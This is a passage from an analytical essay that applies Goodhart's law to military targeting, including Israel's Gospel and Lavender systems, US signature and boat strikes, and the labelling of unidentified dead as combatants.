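But the demand for targets came first. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* explains that in earlier wars the air force ran out of known targets within a few weeks, and that the army created the directorate to prevent this. When the target bank ran low in 2023, according to the NZ Herald, the army used the Gospel to refill it and keep up the pace of the bombing. A system meant to prevent a shortage will produce targets whether or not many good ones remain. The definition of a target may also have widened. Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, says the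 Gospel's categories include the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacked to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas.

The army has not published the Gospel's precision at any rate of output, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from better information and how much from a lower threshold. Mimran, who thinks that Western armies must adopt such tools, told the Post that AI had changed the pace of targeting but that he did not think it had changed the quality.

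### Can the highest scorers be worse than the middling ones?

Everything so far assumes that a higher score always means better odds that a target is correct. That holds when errors follow a bell curve, as in the worked example, but it can fail when a few errors are enormous. In that case, a force can't avoid mistakes by raising the threshold.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's Law, with an Application to Value Alignment*, study how the relationship between a goal and a measure changes as someone pushes the measure higher. Pushing it further becomes useless for the goal under a weak Goodhart's law and harmful under a strong one. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. A long tail can cause the strong version.

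Large targeting errors may occur consistently for certain types of people, rather than as rare accidents of the data. A reporter who covers an insurgency travels to the places where insurgents live and phones their spokesmen. An aid worker drives between front-line towns on a regular schedule and keeps changing SIM cards as the networks fail. Software that looks for couriers measures these habits, so people in these jobs can score higher than most real fighters, who may live quietly at home for weeks.

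To see the effect, go back to the invented territory, with fighters averaging 2 again, and let 1,000 of its 485,000 civilians have jobs of this kind. Give them scores that average 4, with the same spread as everyone else. Precision now depends on the threshold like this:

| Threshold | Names on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8,567 | 54% |
| 3 | 3,875 | 61% |
| 3.5 | 1,806 | 55% |
| 4 | 857 | 40% |
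| 5 | 179 | 11% |

Precision is best at a threshold of about 3 and gets worse in both directions. Fighters make up 68 per cent of the people who score between 3 and 4, but only 40 per cent of those who score above 4. If a commander responded to complaints by striking only the highest scorers, reporters and aid workers would make up a larger share of the people killed than before. Over the range of scores a force would use, 1,000 unusual people in half a million have the same effect as a heavy tail, although the scores don't have one in the strict mathematical sense because each group follows a bell curve.

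At the top of the scale, selecting more strictly by score makes the list worse, which is the familiar form of Goodhart's law. A force could have both problems in the same war, with reporters near the top of its list and, as it lowers the threshold, policemen and other civilians near the bottom.

The evidence that this has happened is thin. Zaidan is a striking case because his job explains his score so well, but he is one man, and the NSA's label may have come from somewhere other than the software. For Lavender, the officers who spoke to +972 and Local Call remembered civil defence workers and police appearing when the staff widened the definition of an operative, as we would expect from dilution at the bottom of the list. But civil defence workers were also in the training data, and if the software learned from them as examples of militants, some of their colleagues would have had high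 ratings from the start. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to check the mistakes separately for each range of scores, because a single error rate for the whole list, such as Lavender's 10 per cent, doesn't show where the mistakes are.

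## What happens when criteria are used outside the conditions they were built for?

In the invented territory, the force measured and used its score on the same population. Real forces often apply a criterion in new conditions, by keeping a rule from one war for the next or by training software on one set of images and using it in a different landscape. The resulting failures are extremal Goodhart effects.

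Suppose a force treats a truckload of armed men as a sign of fighters. In one district, 100 of every 1,000 groups of travellers are fighters. Sixty of those 100 ride armed in trucks, and so do 18 of the 900 civilian groups, so the sign is right 77 per cent of the time. In a second district, fighters are just as common and travel the same way, but more civilians carry rifles on the road. There, 270 of the 900 civilian groups ride armed in trucks, so the sign is right 18 per cent of the time.

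The 18 civilian trucks in the first district are regressional error, and anyone who checked a sample there would have found them. The extra 252 in the second district arose without any change in threshold or base rate, and no sample from the first district, however large, would have revealed them.

The form of extremal Goodhart depends on why civilians in the second district carry rifles. If people in both districts carry them wherever the roads are dangerous, and the first district has few dangerous roads, then one rule that accounted for road danger would work in both places. The force left that term out, which is model insufficiency. If men in the second district carry rifles as part of ordinary dress, and nobody in the first does, the world works differently there and the force faces a regime change. The distinction is not sharp, because a statistician can always turn a regime change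 into a missing term by adding "which district" to the formula. A force mainly needs to know whether its data from the first district contained any sign of the problem.

Goodhart's law explains only part of this problem. Manheim and Garrabrant describe how selecting for high scores can push the user into unfamiliar conditions. An order to start using a rule in another country can do the same without any search for high scores. This is ordinary out-of-sample use, and Goodhart's law applies only to the extent that a demand for targets motivated the order.

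### Software that meets unfamiliar pictures

Image recognition gives the clearest cases, because engineers know which pictures they trained on. In December 2021 the news site Defense One reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, about an experimental target-recognition program. Its training pictures came from a sensor used to find a single missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then tried it on pictures from another sensor, used to find several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said that the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but was 90 per cent confident in its answers. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

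The proxy here is the program's confidence figure, and the goal is to identify missiles correctly. The two presumably agreed for pictures like those in training, but not for pictures taken from the new angle. An operator who believed the figure would expect 10 mistakes in every 100 identifications and get about 75. This looks like model insufficiency, since the program had learned only one view of a missile, though a missile keeps its shape whichever way the camera points. The problem is not merely regressional, because more tests on the old pictures would not have revealed it.

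Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in drone and satellite images. In snow, Maven's figure dropped below 30 per cent. The gap between 84 and 60 is ordinary inaccuracy. The further drop in snow is an extremal Goodhart effect, because only the conditions have changed. The soldiers' 84 per cent was an overall figure, though, and they may also do worse in snow.

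These numbers are old for such a fast-moving field and are a poor guide to what current software can do, but the underlying mechanism is more likely to persist. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes "brittleness", a rapid decline in performance when a system meets conditions outside its training data, including changes that a person would think irrelevant. In one of its examples, engineers train a weapon on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment then fits the system more closely to Europe, so it may perform badly in the tropics even though its training data included them.

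That example is reasoning rather than a test result, but it is closer to Goodhart's law than the Air Force case is. The engineers are optimising a proxy, the score on European trials, and the more they optimise it, the less well it predicts performance elsewhere. A system's safe range may therefore be narrower than its training data suggest. A commander would need to know its accuracy for each season, terrain and camera angle tested.

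### Signature strikes in Pakistan

Nobody has published an equivalent of the training set for signature strikes, so it is harder to say where those criteria originally worked. The best candidate is Pakistan's tribal areas, along the Afghan border, in the years around 2010. Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters trained there and crossed into Afghanistan to attack American troops. The goal was to identify these fighters using proxies a drone could watch, such as armed groups heading for the border or men drilling in a remote compound. Few other people in those places did these things, so the proxies had a fair chance of being right.

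In a lecture reported by UCLA, Kevin Jon Heller said that signature strikes made up the overwhelming majority of American drone attacks. The Opinio Juris notice of his paper cites a Reuters finding that only 8 per cent of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were leaders or organisers. The other 460 may well have been fighters, since most members of any armed group are not leaders. But the CIA would rarely have known their names, so it would have had only their behaviour and location to go on.

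Heller (2013), in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, collected the signatures that journalists and officials had described and judged each one against the principle of distinction. His verdicts fall into three groups:

| Heller's verdict under the law of war | Reported signatures |
|---|---|
| Can be lawful | Planning attacks; transporting weapons; handling explosives; being in an al-Qaeda compound; being in an al-Qaeda training camp |
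| Unlawful | Being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity; consorting with known militants; armed men travelling in trucks in an area that al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch controls; a "suspicious" camp in such an area |
| Depends on further evidence | Armed men travelling towards a conflict; operating a training camp; training to join al-Qaeda; being a "facilitator"; being in a rest area |

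Heller assesses whether signatures are legal, which is related to whether they are accurate. The signatures he accepts are mostly acts that come close to meeting the legal test, or presence in places that hardly anyone but a fighter would enter. Those he rejects rest on a person's age, sex, company or neighbourhood, and their accuracy depends on local custom. "A man of military age in this valley" could be a decent guide if the valley contained one camp and no villages, but in a town the same rule would describe half the adults. Heller also finds that most of the signatures that pass under the law of war would fail under human rights law, which governs killing outside armed conflict.

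Officials doubted even the better signatures. In May 2012 the New York Times reported that some in the State Department thought the CIA's criteria were too lax. They joked that the agency saw "three guys doing jumping jacks" and thought it was a training camp. They also pointed out that men loading fertiliser into a truck could be bomb-makers or farmers.

Even within the tribal areas, a criterion can fit one place and fail in another nearby. A gathering of men with rifles is probably a meeting of fighters if it is at a mountain compound, but in a market town it may be the local court. In March 2011 a strike at Datta Khel killed about 40 people at a jirga, a council of elders, that had met near a bus depot to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. A few Taliban members seem to have attended. American officials insisted that the dead were militants, while Pakistan's army chief called them peaceful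 citizens.

### The same signs in Yemen and Somalia

In April 2012 the Washington Post reported that President Obama had approved strikes in Yemen on people whose identities the US did not know. Much as in Pakistan, the US was looking for members of al-Qaeda's local branch and treated armed men in trucks as one sign of them. But many Yemeni tribesmen routinely carry rifles, including to market and to weddings, so this sign distinguishes fighters from other men much less well there.

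In December 2013 a drone hit a convoy near Rada, Yemen, and killed 12 men. Human Rights Watch, which interviewed survivors and relatives, concluded that the convoy was a wedding procession and that some, if not all, of the dead may have been civilians. American officials said they were targeting a named al-Qaeda member and that those killed were militants. If they were targeting a named man, this was not purely a signature strike. The case still shows that a line of trucks full of armed men is weak evidence of militancy in that part of the country.

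The problem is different in Somalia, where clans and regional governments keep their own armed forces. Many of these forces fight al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that American strikes target, so carrying a weapon doesn't show that someone belongs to it. In September 2016 a US strike near Galkayo killed soldiers of the Galmudug regional government. The US military first described the dead as al-Shabaab fighters and later accepted that they belonged to a local militia. It said the strike had defended Somali troops and their American advisers, so by its account the men were targeted for shooting as well as for being armed. Galmudug officials blamed false information from a rival region. If they were right, the failure was partly due to deliberate deception.

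Yemen looks like a regime change in the statistical sense, since rifles mean something different there. The Somali case is closer to model insufficiency, because Pakistan's tribal areas, where the criteria were developed, also had militias that fought the Taliban. Close study of that setting could have shown that a weapon does not reveal which side a man is on. A sharper camera would not have helped much in Yemen or Somalia, because the operators could already see the rifles and trucks quite well. They misjudged, or risked misjudging, what those things implied.

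The critics' general claim has some support. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* reports that the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, found in 2015 that signature strikes confused civilian and combatant conduct in certain cultures. According to the article, the US sometimes targeted men in Pakistan and Yemen because they were of military age and lived in a particular town. The article warns that software trained on data from those campaigns would learn the same confusion.

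The best counterargument is that the tactic reached people whom the CIA could not otherwise find. In June 2015 a strike in Yemen killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, the head of al-Qaeda's branch there, and the Washington Post reported that the CIA had not known he was among the men it was attacking. So the CIA could still hit an important target with a criterion it had moved to Yemen. Five months earlier, a strike on a compound in the Pakistani border region had killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. That failure was not extremal, because the CIA was right that the compound belonged to al-Qaeda and was using a signature of the kind Heller accepts, in the region the criteria were built for.

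Nobody can tell from public figures how much worse the criteria performed outside the conditions they were built for. The Intercept (2018) cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's estimate that at least 850 American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia since 2001 had killed 4,100 to 6,200 people, including 600 to 1,250 civilians. These totals combine strikes on named people with signature strikes across all three countries. The official record would also be a poor check if, as the New York Times reported, officials counted dead men of military age as combatants by default.

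### Boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific

On 2 September 2025 the US military began destroying boats that it accuses of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific too. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) cites a count by the news agency UPI in which a strike on 30 November 2026 was the 73rd the military had disclosed. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) reports that another strike on 5 December brought the death toll to at least 248, although UPI had already counted 249 deaths before that strike.

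Officials have given different accounts of how much they know about the people on board. After the first strike, President Trump wrote that the dead were "positively identified" members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, according to a CNN report published by KION. But the order under which the military acts, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 5 August, reportedly did not require it to identify anyone before an attack. *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a federal judge's ruling on a request for the government's legal memo, sets out this history.

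In October 2025 Pentagon officials told members of Congress much the same thing. The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn't Know Who Exactly It's Killing* (2025) quotes Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who attended, as saying that they "just need to show a connection" to a designated terrorist organisation or an affiliate. Latin Times, citing CNN, reports that Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told lawmakers that the campaign relies on intelligence about the vessel. The public statements fit that description. For the strike of 30 November 2026, the military's Southern Command cited a fast boat on an established smuggling route and "confirmed intelligence" that it was involved in trafficking. It did not name the six dead or say what drugs they were carrying.

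The proxy is the boat's route and type, together with intelligence that ties it to a listed group. For the administration, the goal is to destroy cartel shipments, and the proxy suits that fairly well. Critics hold that a force may kill only people who are lawful targets, and a boat's cargo does not settle whether the people aboard are.

#### The legal argument

The administration says that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels it has designated as terrorist organisations, and that the President can act in self-defence and as commander in chief. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote a classified opinion on the strikes. Engelmayer dates the opinion to 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike. According to officials who spoke to The Intercept (2025), the opinion treats the drugs as the military target because selling them pays for the cartels'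 side of the war.

Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum*, by two law-of-war scholars who reject that theory, explains that the US has long counted some "war-sustaining" objects as military targets, mainly those that earn the enemy money. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual cites Confederate cotton in the American Civil War and Taliban narcotics in Afghanistan as examples. US forces also bombed oil tankers belonging to the Islamic State group (ISIL). In a later memo, on the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, the Office of Legal Counsel extended the idea from objects to people and treated civilians who assist in war-sustaining activities as direct participants in hostilities.

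The two scholars reply that most states and expert groups reject the theory even for objects. They argue that applying it to people also contradicts the Pentagon's own practice. Before US aircraft attacked ISIL's tankers, they dropped leaflets urging the drivers to leave, which would have made no sense if the drivers had been lawful targets. The experts the ICRC consulted thought that a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position is taking part in the fighting, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. A man taking cocaine to market is several steps further removed from the fighting than either driver.

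An earlier Just Security article argues that no armed conflict exists, so human rights law applies, and concludes that the drugs, boats and crews are unlawful targets under either that law or the law of war. Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, wrote in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strikes amount to the crime against humanity of murder. Trump has defended them as necessary to curb the drug supply and fatal overdoses among Americans. Saul responds that there is growing evidence they have not reduced trafficking, and that they have focused on cocaine rather than fentanyl.

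#### Which step left the old range?

Two inferences could fail here. The first is from the signs to the cargo, and the US Coast Guard has used similar signs for decades to decide which boats to stop. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican opponent of the strikes, has cited Coast Guard figures in which between a fifth and a quarter of the boats it boarded carried no drugs. These were regressional errors under the conditions the signs were developed for, and they resulted in delayed journeys. Applying the same rate to 73 strikes would give 15 to 18 boats without drugs, but that is itself an out-of-sample guess, because the military may require stronger evidence to fire than the Coast Guard does to board.

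The change of regime affects the second link, from "connected to a listed group" to "may be killed". The US developed that link against al-Qaeda and its allies, whose members were mostly part of an organisation that fought American forces. Even in that campaign, Heller rejected mere association as a signature. A smuggling crew may have no part in any such organisation. Associated Press reporters who visited villages on Venezuela's Paria peninsula in autumn 2025 found that several of the dead had been running drugs. They were mostly labourers and fishermen on their first or second trip, for about $500 or more each.

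If the intelligence were perfect and every boat carried cocaine for a cartel, the regressional error would be zero, but the second problem would remain. The administration does not accept that the second problem is an error. It has argued for a wider definition of the target, under which the proxy may be working as intended. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (Lieber Institute, 2026) uses "warification" for this kind of expansion, in which activities outside war come to count as part of it. Extremal Goodhart describes a criterion that no longer tracks a fixed goal, so it does not cover a government that changes the goal. The dispute over the boats is largely about whether the government may do that.

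The facts about particular boats remain hard to establish. Ecuadorian fishermen who survived a strike have sued. The families of two Trinidadian men have also sued, saying the men were coming home from farm work in Venezuela. Investigators can question survivors, which provides a rare check on the proxy. According to Jacobs, Pentagon officials said they could not hold or try the survivors of one attack because they could not meet the burden of proof. This doesn't show that the men were innocent, because a criminal trial demands a great deal of proof, and some officials suspected that the administration was protecting secret sources.

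Most strikes leave even less to examine, because the crew usually dies and the cargo burns or sinks. One exception was a June 2026 strike in the eastern Pacific that killed two people and left six survivors, according to Associated Press' *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026). The Coast Guard found out whether its suspicion was right when it boarded a boat, but a missile destroys most of the evidence the military would need to do the same.

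## What happens when a force's own actions change what the proxy measures?

Even when a strike leaves little evidence of who was killed, the force has to classify the dead. It later uses those records to judge whether its targeting criteria work. If it classified the dead by assumption, the records will match that assumption whether or not it was true.

The result is a causal Goodhart effect. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms of it, and armed forces have produced something close to each. They have labelled unknown dead men as enemies, ordered people out of an area and treated anyone still there as hostile, and carried out strikes that change who phones and visits whom. The published evidence is good for the first, fairly good for the second and thin for the third.

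### Recording unknown men as enemies

Becker and Shane (2012), in *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will*, described how the Obama administration counted civilian deaths from drone strikes. According to several officials, the method in effect treated all males of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Under the ICRC's guidance, by contrast, a person is presumed protected before an attack if doubt remains.

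Suppose a force counts every adult man it kills as a combatant unless later evidence shows he was a civilian. If a strike on a wanted man also kills six unidentified men, the force records seven combatants and no civilians, whether the six were his fighters, his neighbours, or three of each. This is metric manipulation, as when a teacher alters the marks in the register.

The officials may well have believed what they wrote down, although the term suggests fraud. They told Becker and Shane that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda operative, were "probably up to no good". One said that al-Qaeda was insular and paranoid, and that innocent neighbours didn't ride to the border in trucks full of guns and bombs. That argument is fair for the trucks but much weaker for a gathering like the council of elders at Datta Khel. Even inside an al-Qaeda compound, the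 assumption would have misclassified Giovanni Lo Porto, the Italian hostage whom an American strike killed in January 2015. The US eventually learned of that mistake, probably because two governments had been searching for the hostages. Few of the others killed in Pakistan's tribal areas had a government searching for them.

The counting method may explain why officials claimed so few civilian deaths. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in 2011 that strikes had not killed a single noncombatant in a year. Another senior official said civilian deaths in Pakistan under Obama were in the "single digits". Three former senior intelligence officials told Becker and Shane they could not believe that figure. ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama’s Standard on Drone Strike Deaths* compared these claims with independent counts, which ranged from the high double digits in Pakistan alone to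 the high triple digits with Yemen and Somalia included.

The same assumption could also have affected decisions about future strikes. Obama wanted to decide personally on any strike for which the CIA lacked "near certainty" that no civilians would die, and Becker and Shane wrote that the counting method did little to constrain him. If planners applied the assumption in advance, a group of unknown men would have added nothing to the expected civilian toll. No published document confirms that planners did this, so it remains an inference.

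It is also unclear how widely the rule applied. An administration official told ProPublica that the Times report was "not wrong", but gave a narrower example of men in a house where the US knew someone was building explosives or plotting an attack. ProPublica could not establish whether the method covered all covert strikes or only the CIA's. A year later a White House fact sheet, quoted in Common Dreams' *6 Months After Obama Promised to Divulge More on Drones* (2013), said it was "not the case" that the US deemed all military-aged males near a target to be combatants. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, thought this might mark a major change, but it might also have been a denial that the broad rule had ever existed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, military doctrine also doesn't define "military-age male",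 and in parts of Afghanistan the similar term "fighting-age male" covered anyone from 15 to 70.

#### Operation Haymaker

The military seems to have used a similar default in Afghanistan. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* draws on leaked slides about Operation Haymaker, a special operations campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in the north-eastern provinces of Kunar and Nuristan. Each mission aimed to kill or capture one particular person, whom the slides call a "jackpot" if the mission succeeded. For five months of 2012 they give these results:

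| | Raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| People captured | 61 | none listed |
| Intended targets killed or captured | 13 | 19 |
| "Success rate" in the slides | 48% | 70% |
| Intended targets as a share of all killed or captured | 21% | 12% |

The last row is calculated from the others. About 88 per cent of the people the airstrikes killed were not the intended targets, or 89 per cent if the slides' count of 155 excludes the jackpots. Over the longer period from January 2012 to February 2013, airstrikes killed 219 people, about 35 of them intended targets, so about 84 per cent were not.

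The success rate in the slides is jackpots divided by missions, so a strike that kills the wanted man and nine others scores the same as one that kills him alone. Airstrikes come out well ahead of raids by this measure, but behind them when jackpots are divided by the number of people killed or captured. The campaign's own assessment was less favourable than the 70 per cent figure, finding that the strikes had killed about one al-Qaeda target a year.

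Some of the unintended targets around a Taliban commander were surely Taliban themselves, but the military labelled the other dead "enemy killed in action", or EKIA. According to the unnamed intelligence worker who leaked the slides, quoted in The Intercept's introduction to the series, men kept that label unless evidence emerged after their deaths that they were not enemies. Only the source describes this rule, and the Pentagon declined to comment, but one slide fits it closely. After a strike in November 2012 aimed at Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander, the report recorded one enemy killed in action while confirmation that the dead man was Munib was still pending.

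### Emptying an area

In Vietnam, American and South Vietnamese forces declared some areas free-fire zones, where they could shoot without the usual clearance from local officials. They reasoned that because they had moved the inhabitants out or warned them to leave, anyone who remained was Viet Cong or was helping them. In Operation Cedar Falls, in January 1967, troops removed about 6,000 villagers from the Iron Triangle, a Viet Cong stronghold near Saigon, and razed their villages. General Bernard Rogers, who took part, wrote in the army's study of the operation that he flew over the area two days after it ended and saw many people on bicycles and on foot who appeared to be Viet Cong. He may have been right, because the Viet Cong did come back, but a farmer cycling home to dig up his rice would have looked the same from a helicopter.

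Ordering everyone out of a zone can make presence there a much better sign that someone is a fighter. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 people, 300 are fighters, so before any order 3 per cent of the people there are fighters. If 95 per cent of the civilians and a fifth of the fighters obey an order to leave, 485 civilians and 240 fighters remain, and fighters make up 33 per cent of those left. If 99 per cent of the civilians obey instead, the figure is 71 per cent.

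Staying behind after a warning is still a poor basis for shooting someone. In the first case, a soldier who believes that everyone who remains is hostile will be wrong two times out of three. The result also depends on who can leave. Fighters are often young and mobile, while many of the civilians who stay are old, ill or guarding a harvest. If four-fifths of the fighters leave with the crowd, fighters make up only 11 per cent of those who remain. Under the law of war, civilians who ignore a warning are still civilians.

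This case most closely resembles intervention on a shared cause, one of the forms of Goodhart effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Before the evacuation order, living in a Viet Cong village made someone both more likely to be Viet Cong and more likely to be seen there. Emptying the village removed that shared cause, so presence then depended on whatever kept people there or brought them back. The match is loose because the force issued the order partly to strengthen the link between presence and hostility.

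The order also changes what soldiers expect to see. A soldier in an earlier Gaza war, quoted in London Review of Books' *The Day After*, recalled that "there were not supposed to be any people in the area", because the army had dropped leaflets and bombardment had left little standing. *The Day After* describes an Israeli doctrine that puts the safety of soldiers above that of the enemy's civilians. Under that doctrine, soldiers may see a one-in-three chance that a figure is hostile as enough reason to fire.

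#### The Netzarim corridor

During the war that began in October 2023, Israeli forces took over a strip about seven kilometres wide that runs across Gaza to the sea. They removed the residents and demolished their homes. An analysis by Adi Ben-Nun of Hebrew University, cited in Misbar (2024), found that they had destroyed at least 750 buildings. *‘No Civilians–Everyone’s a Terrorist’* (Kubovich, 2024), published in Haaretz in December 2024, quotes officers and soldiers, most of them anonymous, who described a boundary that appeared on no map and in no official order. They said troops shot anyone who crossed it. One officer said the zone extended "as far as a sniper can see", and a fighter said that it moved by 500 metres from one day to the next.

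The army treated crossing the corridor as a sign of hostility, but its corridor separated northern Gaza from the south, so people also had to cross it for reasons unrelated to fighting, such as visiting family. One soldier described a tank firing on four unarmed people whom a drone had spotted walking normally. Three died. The fourth raised his hands, and an interrogator questioned him and ordered his release. He had been trying to reach his uncles in the north.

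According to the officers, Brigadier General Yehuda Vach, who commanded Division 252, treated everyone who entered as a terrorist on reconnaissance. Women were treated as scouts or as men in disguise, they said, and troops could kill anyone on a bicycle as a collaborator. Part of this has a legal argument behind it, because acting as a lookout can count as direct participation in hostilities, even if the person is unarmed. But that argument applies only to people who are actually scouting. If walking, cycling and being a woman all count as signs of scouting, a person inside the line can do nothing that would count as evidence of innocence.

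By then the zone had become a way of labelling the dead, as in the Haymaker slides. In one case soldiers killed a boy of about 16, photographed his body and took his phone. Within hours they learned he was a civilian, but their battalion commander still congratulated them that evening on killing a terrorist. When someone objected, he replied that anyone who crossed the line was a terrorist, "no exceptions".

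The army announced that the division's forces had killed more than 200 militants, but an officer in the division's command said intelligence staff had confirmed only ten of the dead as known Hamas operatives. Standard procedure was to photograph the dead where possible and send the details to intelligence. Ten is a minimum, since troops could not photograph every body and some fighters may not have been in any file. The officer said nobody questioned the announcement.

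The soldiers also said units competed. One officer blamed the army spokesman's announcements of casualty figures: "If Division 99 kills 150 [people], the next unit aims for 200." This recalls the body counts of Vietnam. Where anyone who crosses a line is counted as a terrorist, a unit can raise its total by moving the line, though none of the soldiers said a commander had done so for that purpose.

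The army denied the statements attributed to Vach and said its forces in the corridor followed established procedures, with plans and orders approved at the highest level. It also said that they struck only military objectives and took many steps to spare civilians, and that it investigated suspected violations. It gave the same defence to the news agency AFP, which noted in *Israel army pushes back against media report on Gaza civilian killings* that Haaretz quoted mostly unnamed soldiers. The approval of plans at the top doesn't contradict accounts of a boundary that appeared in no official order. In 2025 a reservist who had served three tours in Gaza described similar rules to Sky News. Common Dreams quotes him as saying of people in the no-go zones, "If they're inside, they're dangerous."

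### Calls, funerals and rescues

Intelligence analysts often look for new suspects among the contacts of known ones. The Haymaker slides include a "link analysis" that surrounds Munib's name with the faces of six other men. In the year to September 2012, the American special operations task force in Afghanistan reported killing or capturing 1,239 targets and 709 "associates" of targets. A strike or raid changes who is in contact with whom, because relatives ring each other, neighbours dig through the rubble, and people who had not met for years come to the funeral.

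Suppose a listed man has 4 comrades and 20 relatives and neighbours. The force flags anyone whose phone is in touch with three listed phones in a week. In an ordinary week, the rule flags 3 of the comrades and 1 relative, so 75 per cent of those flagged are fighters. Then the force kills the man. Some of the other listed men are his cousins, and the family calls them about the burial. The rule now flags the same 3 comrades and 12 relatives and neighbours, so only 20 per cent of those flagged are fighters. If the force adds all 15 to its list, their phones count as listed phones the following week, and more people will qualify.

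This is the intermediary form of causal Goodhart. Membership of a group normally leads to contact, which shows up in phone records, but the strike also causes contact among people who are not members. The calls about the burial would not have happened if the force had only listened and never fired.

The example is invented, and the mechanism is an inference. No published record shows a target list growing in this way, and a competent analyst could discount calls made in the days after a death. The NSA's SKYNET project deliberately avoided following chains of calls outward from known suspects. The nearest evidence concerns gatherings rather than phones. In February 2012 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that CIA drones in Pakistan had killed at least 50 civilians who had gone to help victims of earlier strikes, and had attacked funerals. American officials disputed its findings.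 In the cases it described, the first strike caused the gathering that the second one hit. Some fighters do attend a commander's funeral, so attendance is some evidence that a person is a fighter, but it mostly shows that the person knew the dead man.

A strike can also change the person it is aimed at. According to The Intercept, a business rival falsely told the Americans that Haji Matin, a timber trader in Kunar's Korengal Valley, was a militant. They bombed his home, killing several members of his family, and took over one of his lumberyards as an outpost. Matin became a formidable insurgent leader. Judged by his later conduct, the accusation would have looked correct, although it was false when the Americans acted on it. Matt Trevithick, a researcher who travelled widely in Kunar, said that when everyone looks like the enemy, soldiers start shooting, and then "people actually do become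 the enemy".

#### Do strike results train the software?

Critics of AI targeting sometimes suggest a larger loop, in which the force strikes people whom a program flags, records them as militants, and then uses those records to train the program further. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and war, makes part of this argument in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025). She argues that software reproduces and amplifies the categories in its training data, and that the danger is greatest when those data consist of proxy signals and guilt by association. Of Haymaker's 219 dead, about 35 were people the force had set out to kill. If someone had added all 219 to a training set as examples of enemies, the rest would have trained the program to classify men near a target as enemies.

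There is no public evidence that any force has fed the results of its strikes back into its targeting models. RUSI recommends that armies do this, because otherwise a model repeats its errors and may get worse as conditions change. It found no indication that the Israeli army was doing so, and noted a report that the army had stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. Feedback could improve a system like Lavender if someone had established who the dead were, but labels like EKIA (enemy killed in action) would reinforce the system's existing mistakes.

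### Named and unnamed dead in Gaza

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported the largest internal check to become public. Its figures came from a database that Israeli military intelligence keeps, which lists 47,653 Palestinians whom the army considers active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 the database marked 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all. According to a source familiar with the database, each death marked certain is linked to a specific piece of intelligence.

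By then Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. If the dead on the list were the only fighters among them, 83 per cent of the dead were civilians, or 86 per cent if only the certain deaths count. Israeli officials had been giving very different totals for militants killed:

| Date | Who gave the figure | Militants killed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Senior security official | over 10,000 |
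| December 2023 | Military assessment for the government | 7,860 |
| February 2024 | Army spokesman, then the army a week later | 13,000, then 12,000 |
| August 2024 | Army | 17,000 |
| October 2024 | Army | 14,000 |
| November 2024 | Prime Minister Netanyahu | close to 20,000 |
| January 2025 | Chief of Staff Halevi | 20,000 |
| May 2025 | Intelligence database | 8,900 |

A running total of deaths can fall only when someone corrects it or counts differently, and this one fell three times before the database figure. An official security source told the reporters that the early numbers were estimates based largely on commanders' statements such as "I killed five terrorists". Another intelligence source, who had accompanied troops on the ground, said that people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". A battalion in Rafah recorded as terrorists about 100 people it had killed,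 though one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed.

The field reports counted a dead person as a militant unless someone objected, while the database did so only after an analyst had matched him to a name. The field reports therefore count some civilians as fighters, and the database leaves out members of either group whose bodies nobody identified, as well as people who fought without belonging to either. The true number probably lies between the two counts, as the intelligence sources also said.

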